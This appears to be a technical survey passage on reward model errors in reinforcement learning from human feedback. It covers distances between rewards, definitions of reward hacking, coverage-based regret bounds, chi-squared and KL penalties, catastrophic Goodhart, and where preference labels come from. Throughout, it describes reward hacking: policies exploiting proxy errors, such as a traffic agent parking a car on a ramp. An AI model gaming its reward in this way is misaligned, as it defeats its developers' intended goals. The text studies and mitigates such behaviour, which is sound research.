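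Having the same best policy is a much weaker requirement than ranking all policies alike. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards have the same optimal policies whenever the same actions are optimal in every state, however differently they score the other actions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of relying on this weaker requirement with three destinations. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward model ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on it correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred destination. An agent whose training stops early may also end up at C.

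### Outputs in the right order, policies in the wrong one

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose policy A always gives a response with a true reward of 1, while policy B gives a response with a true reward of 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise one with a true reward of 0. B is the better policy, with a return of 1.2. If the reward model scores the responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 1 and 2, it keeps them in the correct order, but B's learned return is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while A's is still 1.

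The order flips because an average depends on how far apart the rewards are. The true gap between the middling and best responses is twice the gap between the worst and middling ones, but the model makes the two gaps equal. The order of two policies cannot flip under any scoring that keeps the outputs in order if one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given reward. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because B is more likely to earn over 2 but less likely to earn at least 1.

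Ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred output highest, cannot reveal the error. Given enough labels on comparisons of this kind, a developer can find it by checking predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers choose the response worth 3 over the response worth 1 about 88 per cent of the time, whereas scores of 2 and 1 imply 73 per cent.

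### A distance that measures disagreement about policies

Few learned rewards will satisfy the exact condition, so it would help to know how badly a given one fails. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances to measure this. These distances compare two rewards after removing the differences that don't affect how they rank policies.

The first step, canonicalisation, gets rid of shaping and redistribution. Choose any fixed policy π and let V^π(s) be the return that π collects from state s onwards. Then replace the reward with

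c(r)(s, a) = average over s′ of [r(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)]

Averaging over next states removes any redistribution. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, so the terms that shaping added cancel. Normalisation then divides the result by its length, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, so that positive scaling has no effect. The last step measures the ordinary distance between the two normalised rewards.

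Take the three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 3 and learned rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let π choose them equally often. For a single prompt, canonicalising just subtracts the mean:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Canonicalise | −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Normalise | −0.62, −0.15, 0.77 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 |

The distance between the two normalised rewards is 0.19. On this scale, 0 means two rewards rank all policies alike, and 2 means they rank them in opposite order. So the distance between r and 100r is 0, and the distance between 0.01r and −0.01r is 2.

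Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the distance, d, to regret. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound. For a given environment and STARC distance there is a constant U such that, if μ has at least as high a learned return as π,

J(π) − J(μ) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂)

where max J and min J are the highest and lowest true returns of any policy. This covers every pair of policies, including ones that training passes through on its way to the optimum. Theorem 2 gives a matching lower bound. There is another positive constant, L, such that for any two rewards some pair of policies really does lose at least L · (max J − min J) · d. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for the worst loss to be small, relative to what is at stake. Any other distance with both properties agrees with a STARC distance up to constant factors.

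In the three-response example, the worst pair consists of a policy that always gives the middling response and one that gives the best and the worst equally often. Both have a learned return of 1, but their true returns are 1 and 1.5. A developer who chooses the first loses 0.5, a sixth of the full range of 3. In larger environments nobody can find the worst pair by hand, and the theorems guarantee that U and L exist but don't give their values. The theorems therefore better support using the distance to compare reward models than using it to estimate regret.

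### EPIC and DARD

STARC improves on two earlier distances. Gleave and colleagues proposed one of them, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which also removes shaping and scale. To cancel the shaping, EPIC averages rewards over transitions between independently drawn states, even if the robot could not get from one to the other. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. Because EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, it still applies if the environment changes after training.

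That independence weakens what EPIC can guarantee. Gleave and colleagues bound the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward by

16K · ‖r‖ · EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ measures the size of the reward and K allows for transitions that are more common under the optimal policies than in the data used to compute the distance. With uniform data, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖r‖ could then exceed a million. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to all pairs of policies but object to its form. The size of a reward can be large even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good, so a loss that looks small beside ‖r‖ may be most of what there was to lose. No lower bound is possible either without knowing the environment, as Gleave and colleagues point out. If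 every action leads to a random state and the reward depends only on the state, all policies have the same return and no reward model can do any harm.

EPIC also has a practical problem with learned rewards, because it uses their scores for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model was not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) replace them with transitions drawn from a model of the environment, and call the resulting measure DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). They tested it on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with two reward models. Policies trained on the one learned from numerical scores earned an average true return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for the one learned from preference labels. EPIC, computed from random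 actions, put the worse model closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better model. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one.

DARD has no bound on regret, and its adjustment still includes some impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

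Skalse and colleagues compared all three distances in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They drew 49,152 pairs of rewards and calculated how closely each distance tracked the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

| Distance | Transitions used | Bounds on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Between any two states | Upper, relative to reward size | 0.778 |
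| DARD | From a model of the environment | None proved | 0.782 |
| STARC | From the environment | Upper and lower, relative to range of returns | 0.856 |

These figures use the same norm for all three. Another norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one poor choice lowered the EPIC adjustment's to 0.052, so the last two steps of the recipe can matter as much as the first. The environments were also small enough for exact calculation. When actions have no later consequences, as with single responses, all three adjustments subtract a mean for each prompt, and STARC's advantage disappears.

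In large environments, the distance between two rewards has to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the sampled estimate was about 0.9. The estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. A reward with a second, less important target came out at 1.26 and a random reward at 1.38. The negative of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of the correct 2. The order is right, but a developer who saw only the 0.9 could not tell whether the reward model was seriously wrong or flawless.

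All three distances require the true reward, which developers have only in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial substitute. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, developers can measure the distance from each cheap reward model to a single expensive one trained on far more data. Adding the expensive model's distance from the true reward, which they would still have to estimate, gives an upper bound on each cheap model's distance from the true reward.

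### Rewards that never reverse a comparison

A developer may not need a learned reward to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A learned reward that ties two policies when one is slightly better would do little harm, as long as it never ranks the worse one higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, even if one has ties where the other does not.

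They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1 point. A reward model that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. If it scores one set of rooms higher than another, the first set has at least one more of the two rooms it rewards, and the kitchen can at most make the true rewards equal. A reward model that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

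The safe case depends on the robot never choosing at random. If one policy cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, and another always cleans only the kitchen, their true returns are 0.5 and 1. The model that overlooks the kitchen gives them returns of 0.5 and 0, which reverses their ranking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, roughly meaning that some policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they order all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In the three-response example, suppose a policy gives all three responses with some probability, and 0.1 of the probability moves away from the middling response, 0.04 of it to the best and 0.06 to the worst. The true return changes by 3 × 0.04 − 0.1 = +0.02 and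 the learned return by 2 × 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.02. Outside the two exceptions, some small adjustment like this always raises one return and lowers the other.

The theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded, because the set of all policies whose return is within some small distance of the best contains an open set. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which contains an open set too.

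For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that every true reward has some other reward that is unhackable on the set but is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies' visit distributions all lie on one line, because every reward that is not constant along that line ranks the policies either in one order or in its exact reverse. The theorem also guarantees only that some imperfect reward is safe, and the one a developer has trained may not be.

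Still, finite sets are easier because a few finished policies have a smallest non-zero true gap, and a reward model whose gap errors are all smaller than that reverses no pair. In a continuous set the true gaps can be arbitrarily small, so hardly any error is small enough to rule out reversals. But for the same reason, many of the reversals are trivial. In the example above, moving a thousandth as much probability still reverses the order, but the policies then differ by only 0.00002.

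*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. A single reversal makes a reward hackable, however small it is and even if training would never reach it. The definition also treats both directions of reversal alike, so a policy with a high true return and a low learned return counts against the reward model, although training is unlikely to find it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to produce them. The bound on uniform error already gives a threshold for the difference in true returns, 2ε/(1 − γ).

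Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies with a base policy instead of comparing all pairs. They require the learned and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and they call the learned reward hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The definition ignores small reversals between good policies, and it does not count a reward as hackable if it was unrelated to the goal from the start. The correlation requirement does not limit errors in states and actions the base policy never visits, so a learned reward can meet it and still lead training to a worse policy.

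## Proofs from a bound on the average reward error

Training keeps a reward model's average error small over the labelled data, but a policy may produce outputs that hardly ever occur there. Suppose one output has a probability of 0.001 in the data, and the reward model overrates it by 5 but scores every other output correctly. The average error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. A policy that always produces this output has a learned return 5 above its true return, a thousand times the average error. A developer who checks the reward model on 500 fresh outputs from the same source has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the overrated one.

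The uniform bound covers this case, but only by allowing an error of 5 for every policy, including those that almost never produce the bad output. A bound based on the average error can be much tighter for those policies, but it must include a measure of coverage, which is how well the data represent what the policy does.

### Two bounds on the error in a return

Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the labelled data. For each state and action, the density ratio w = d^π/D compares how often the policy π visits it with how often it occurs in the data. Averaging the error over the policy's visits is the same as averaging w · e over the data, so

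|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ (largest w) · (average of |e| under D) / (1 − γ)

For a single response, the division by 1 − γ has no effect. The policy that always produces the overrated output has a largest ratio of 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, which equals the actual error. A policy that produces it 1 per cent of the time has a largest ratio of 10 and a bound of 0.05, which is also exact.

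In best-of-N sampling from the policy that supplied the data, no ratio exceeds N, because the method can return an output only if it is among the N draws. With 16 draws, the learned return is therefore at most 0.08 too high. It is 0.079 too high if the overrated output is chosen whenever it is drawn. With 1,000 draws, that output appears 63 per cent of the time, and the learned return is 3.2 too high.

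Training can produce far larger ratios, because the ratios for the individual words in a response multiply. If training makes a language model 10 per cent more likely to produce each word of a 100-word response, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times more likely.

One extreme ratio can also ruin this bound even if the policy rarely produces the output concerned. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence avoids this by averaging over the ratios:

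χ²(d^π‖D) = average of (w − 1)² under D

It is zero when the policy visits everything exactly as often as the data do. To turn it into a bound, let ē be the average error under D. The average error over the policy's visits differs from ē by the average of (w − 1)(e − ē) under D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|average of e under d^π − ē| ≤ √[χ²(d^π‖D) · (variance of e under D)]

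For the policy that always produces the overrated output, χ² is 999 and the variance of the error is 0.024975. The square root of their product is 4.995, and adding the average error of 0.005 gives 5, so this bound is exact too.

The two bounds differ greatly for a policy that matches the data except that, one time in a thousand, it gives a response whose data probability is one in a million. The largest ratio is still 1,000, so the density-ratio bound is still 5. But χ² is only about 1, so with the same error variance the χ² bound is about 0.16. To use the χ² bound, however, the developer needs a limit on the squared error, which grows faster than the absolute error when a few errors are very large.

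Huang and colleagues prove that no clever use of the reward model can remove the dependence on coverage. They consider choosing a response to one prompt, with D as the base policy, and measure the coverage of a comparison policy by 1 + χ². For any method of choosing and any coverage value C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a problem in which the method falls short of a comparison policy with coverage value at most C by at least

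¼ · √(C · mean squared error)

With C = 1,000 and a mean squared error of 0.025, as in the example, that is a loss of 1.25.

### Why both policies need coverage

Suppose policy π always gives a common response that the reward model correctly scores at 2. Policy μ always gives a response that has probability 0.001 in the data and a true reward of 5, but the reward model scores it at 0. The average absolute error is again only 0.005, and the data cover π well. Policy π scores 2 higher than μ under the learned reward, but its true reward is 3 lower. To prove that π is better, a developer has to show that the model neither overrates π nor underrates μ, which requires data on both policies.

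More precisely, the data need to cover the visits that one policy makes more often than the other. The error in the policy gap depends only on d^π − d^μ, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step gives

|error in the gap| ≤ √[(variance of e under D) · Σ (d^π − d^μ)²/D] / (1 − γ)

If one policy produces some output more often than the other and that output never occurs in the data, the sum is infinite, and the average error implies nothing about the order of the two policies.

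Comparing a trained policy with its base policy is easier if people labelled the base policy's outputs. Then D is d^μ, the sum becomes χ²(d^π‖d^μ), and only the trained policy can lack coverage.

Finding a nearly optimal policy also requires less than covering every candidate. Let B(π) be an upper bound on the error in π's return, and choose the policy π̂ that maximises Ĵ(π) − B(π) instead of Ĵ(π). If π* is the truly best policy, then

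J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − B(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2B(π*)

The regret depends only on how well the data cover π*. A bad policy with poor coverage does little harm, because its large B counts against it. Huang and colleagues apply this approach, called pessimism, to sampled responses with a method that accepts or rejects draws to imitate a χ²-penalised policy. They prove that its regret matches their lower bound up to constant factors and doesn't increase as more responses are drawn. The regret of best-of-N sampling can increase once N passes a threshold.

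### Correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues object to assuming a uniform bound on the error, because in many realistic failures the true reward and its stand-in differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In their traffic simulation, where average speed stands in for short commutes, the trained policy parks a car on a highway ramp for good, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic on the highway keeps moving fast, but the commutes of drivers stuck behind the parked car grow without limit, so no finite ε bounds the error.

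Their own definition avoids the problem by requiring only a positive correlation over the visits of a base policy π₀. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards over the base policy's visits. Subtract each reward's mean over those visits and divide by its standard deviation, and call the results z and ẑ. The correlation is

ρ = average of z · ẑ under the base policy's visit distribution

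A reward model with a small average error easily meets the requirement. If its mean squared error on the base policy's visits is at most a fraction k of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − k.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy. Let g = (1 − γ)[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ be the true improvement per step in standard deviations, and let ĝ be the same quantity for the learned reward. If π never does anything that the base policy never does, then

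g ≥ (1/ρ) · [ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(d^π‖d^π₀))]

The proof applies the χ² bound to ẑ − ρz instead of to the error. This quantity has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ² over the base policy's visits, and its average over π's visits is ĝ − ρg. The bound therefore gives ĝ − ρg ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²), which rearranges to the theorem.

We can apply the theorem to the overrated output. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and the overrated output has a true reward of 0. The correlation is then high, at 0.988. For the policy that always produces this output, ĝ and the square-root term are both 4.93, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0, which is exactly the true improvement.

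A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/ρ, because ĝ can never exceed √χ². When χ² = 1, the largest improvement the theorem can guarantee is 0.27 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5 and 0.63 at ρ = 0.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective, the learned return per step minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²). Staying with the base policy is always an option, so a policy that exactly maximises this objective is never worse than the base policy under the true reward, but it may not be better. For every ρ between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy beats the base policy under both the learned and the true reward, but the lower bound never rises above zero.

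### Penalising visits instead of actions

This penalty differs in two ways from the usual KL penalty on a policy's choice of actions.

χ² grows faster than KL because it averages the density ratio itself, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. A policy that always gives the overrated output has a χ² divergence of 999 from the base policy but a KL divergence of only 6.9, which a large enough learned reward can outweigh.

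The other is that it compares visit distributions rather than action probabilities. Suppose a policy leaves some state with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and training raises this to 2 per cent. The action probabilities have barely changed, but at γ = 0.99 the policy now spends a third less discounted time in that state. Laidlaw and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no penalty in a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ², can guarantee that a higher penalised return means a true improvement. When a language model gives one response per prompt, there are no later states, so penalising visits is the same as penalising actions.

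Nobody can calculate visit distributions directly in a large environment. The team instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. They tested the method in the traffic simulation and four other settings:

- In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the stand-in omits their political cost.
- In blood glucose control, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the stand-in puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
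- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the stand-in also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.
- A language model trains on a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion plays the part of the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
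|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell well below the base policy's in every setting. Penalising the states visited clearly helped with glucose and tomatoes, where penalising actions achieved little or nothing. The case for χ² over KL is weaker. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. For the language model, the two penalties reached similar results, but χ² was easier to tune. It beat the base policy at five of the nine weights tried, while KL did so at only two. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, one of the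 five KL runs won only 12 per cent of the time against the base policy, while every χ² run won at least half the time.

These results support the method more than the theorem. The team chose the best weights using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. At the heaviest χ² penalty in the four simulated environments, λ = σ̂, no policy can score higher than the base policy because ĝ never exceeds √χ², so exact training would have left the base policy unchanged. But the true reward fell from −72.6 thousand to −113.3 thousand in glucose control and rose from 5.86 to 7.99 in the tomato environment, so the trained policies were evidently not the exact maximisers that the theorem describes.

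### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but ask for more. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the learned one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has a formula:

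worst-case g = ρĝ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − ĝ²)

This follows from splitting the standardised true reward into ρẑ and a remainder √(1 − ρ²) · u, where u is uncorrelated with ẑ. The first part contributes ρĝ. The correlation puts no other limit on u, so in the worst case u is low where the policy has increased its visits. The total change in visits has squared size χ², of which ĝ² lies in the direction of the learned reward. The remaining χ² − ĝ² limits how much u can lower the true reward.

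Because this is the exact worst case, it is never below the guarantee from the earlier theorem. With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and ĝ = 0.9, it guarantees an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.38. But both guarantees are positive under the same condition, ĝ > √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so the new formula doesn't prove any additional policy better than the base policy. It only guarantees larger improvements for policies that already met the condition, and gives training a different target.

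The formula fails if the policy does something that the base policy never does. The correlation doesn't restrict the reward for that behaviour, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method did visit places the base policy never reached, partly because the network that estimates density ratios had too little training. They trained it for longer and compared the two methods in the same five settings. The table shows their results. The worst-case rewards exclude visits to those places and are standardised so that the base policy scores 0.

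| Setting | Assumed ρ | True reward, base policy | True reward, earlier method | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands for true reward) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
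| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the possible damage in traffic and the pandemic, but it lowered the true reward in three of the five settings. Every worst-case figure is still negative, while the base policy's is 0, so keeping the base policy would have been better each time by the criterion that the method maximises. The trained policies did improve on the base policy, but nobody could have proved this from the correlation alone.

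Extra knowledge about the true reward can make the guarantee positive. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. With this assumption, the worst case rose to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they recalculated it with the true reward's actual features, some of which were missing in training.

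A developer also has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case performance, but acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. A value that is too high excludes the true reward, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty does limit the damage when the largest error is bounded, as the ε²/(2β) result shows. Without such a bound, it can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

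e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a probability that shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

Their central theorem says that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has a learned return as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

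(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, and c = 5. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of exceeding it from one in a billion to 0.5 per cent. This raises the average score by about 7.5, with a KL divergence of 0.07. With a threshold of 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence falls to 0.001. If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.07 could raise the average by at most 0.33.

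If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. So the enormous learned return comes entirely from errors, and the policy is no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Increasing the penalty weight β doesn't help, because the gain in learned return can always outgrow the KL penalty.

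A χ² penalty would penalize these policies heavily. Their χ² divergences from the base policy are about 25,000 and 2.5 million, so χ² rises as KL falls. The χ² bound requires only that the error have finite variance, which it does with a 1/x³ tail. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the χ² bound gives no guarantee either.

With light tails, the KL penalty limits how much the learned return can rise for a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed, and the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, a fifth of every increase in the learned return is an increase in the true return, so even a very noisy reward model is useful to train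 on.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normal. Its scores on random token strings were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in learned reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

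A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the learned reward. This works if the true reward is naturally limited, but a trading program trained with capped rewards gets the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a merely large one.

Independence is harder to ensure than light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1. The reward model is exact for responses whose true reward is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4 to the rest. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.52. As the score increases, the average true reward of responses with that score or higher only approaches 1, whereas with independent noise it would grow without limit. Nearly all of these responses are moderately good ones with large positive noise, because responses good enough to score as highly without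 noise are much rarer. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but most high-scoring responses come from the top of the noisy range, where the true reward is close to 1.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward explains why other researchers observe over-optimisation even though the reward models they tested appear to have light tails.

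## Where preference labels come from and the errors they leave

The proofs so far start from a given reward error and show how it affects a comparison of policies. In practice, the size and shape of that error depend heavily on who made the preference labels, what the labellers could see, and which outputs they compared.

### Who does the labelling

Paid annotators usually compare outputs from language models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developers took prompts from a dataset and sampled several responses to each from existing models. A labeller then ranked the responses, judging each only as an answer to that prompt. *TaP* (2025) measures agreement in a similar setup, using 300 prompts that each have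 responses from two different language models.

Users of a product normally see a single response, and the developer records whether they like it or click on it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that such feedback is much easier to collect than comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a person, collected comparisons. Each participant saw a query and two answers side by side and chose the answer they would rather receive.

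Experts label material that others would struggle to judge. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

Language models can also judge answers, usually against written criteria. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models assessed legal answers for faithfulness, correctness and completeness, and assessed whether the system should have answered. A fixed procedure then turned these assessments into preferences.

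The table shows how often two labels for the same pair agreed.

| Labels compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person, three days apart | 75 pairs of answers | 68.0% |
| Two experts | 5,651 pairs of research reports | 71.4% |
| Two annotators | 300 pairs of responses | nearly 80% |
| An annotator and a language model | The same 300 pairs | up to 90.3% |
| Two language models | The same 300 pairs | over 90% |
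| Original and rebuilt AI preferences | Pairs of legal answers | 91.7% |

The 68 per cent in the top row compares with 50 per cent for random choice. It comes from only ten people, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between labellers is due to each labeller's own inconsistency. Participants chose the same answer again 73.9 per cent of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. Replacing the original assessments with those of other judges reversed only 1.2 per cent of the pairs of legal answers.

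*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on its labels, which is too low unless, on every pair, experts either always agree or choose at random. Suppose that on every pair, each expert independently picks the generally preferred report with probability 0.827. Two experts then agree with probability 0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714. A model that always picks the generally preferred report matches an individual expert 82.7 per cent of the time, because only the expert's label is noisy. This may be why language models in *TaP* could agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agreed with each other.

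### Which true reward?

High agreement among AI judges doesn't show that they are right, since similar models may share a bias, such as scoring long answers too high. A reward model that learns from their labels can predict them very well and still be wrong about what users want. We can split its error into two parts:

r̂ − r_users = (r̂ − r_judge) + (r_judge − r_users)

More labels from the judge reduce only the first part. The source of the labels therefore determines which true reward the error is measured against. An expert's labels and a user's labels define different true rewards, and neither has to match the developer's intentions.

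Preference labels also depend on how a developer asks for them. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) finds that language models agree with human labels more often when they score each response separately than when they compare two responses.

Researchers often simulate labels by letting another reward model choose the winner of each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, tested several reward models on comparisons relabelled by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Simulated labels are cheap and consistent, and researchers can calculate the error exactly because they know the reward that produced them. But the model that supplies this reward was itself trained on labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which human-verified labels guide language models that label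 the rest. The resulting labels matched the verified ones better than labels from language models alone or people alone. A small error measured against such a model is weak evidence that a reward model reflects what users want, unless the labelling model is itself close to what they want.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For a prompt x and responses y and y′, the formula for the Bradley–Terry model is

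P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the r̂ that minimises

loss = −Σ log P̂(winner preferred to loser)

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and P̂ is the same formula with r̂ in place of r. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the winner behind by 2, the pair adds 2.13, so training pushes hard against confident mistakes.

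Preference labels can't reveal a number added to the score of every response to a prompt, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes. The number cancels when two policies are compared on the same prompts, but not when the prompts differ. Suppose a reward model adds 2 to every answer about programming. If programming makes up 80 per cent of one policy's prompts and 20 per cent of another's, the first policy gains 1.6 and the second 0.4, a spurious lead of 1.2. The same problem arises in tasks with several steps if labellers only compare actions in the same state, because different policies visit different states. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the ambiguity by adding a third option to every comparison, a reference action whose reward is defined as zero.

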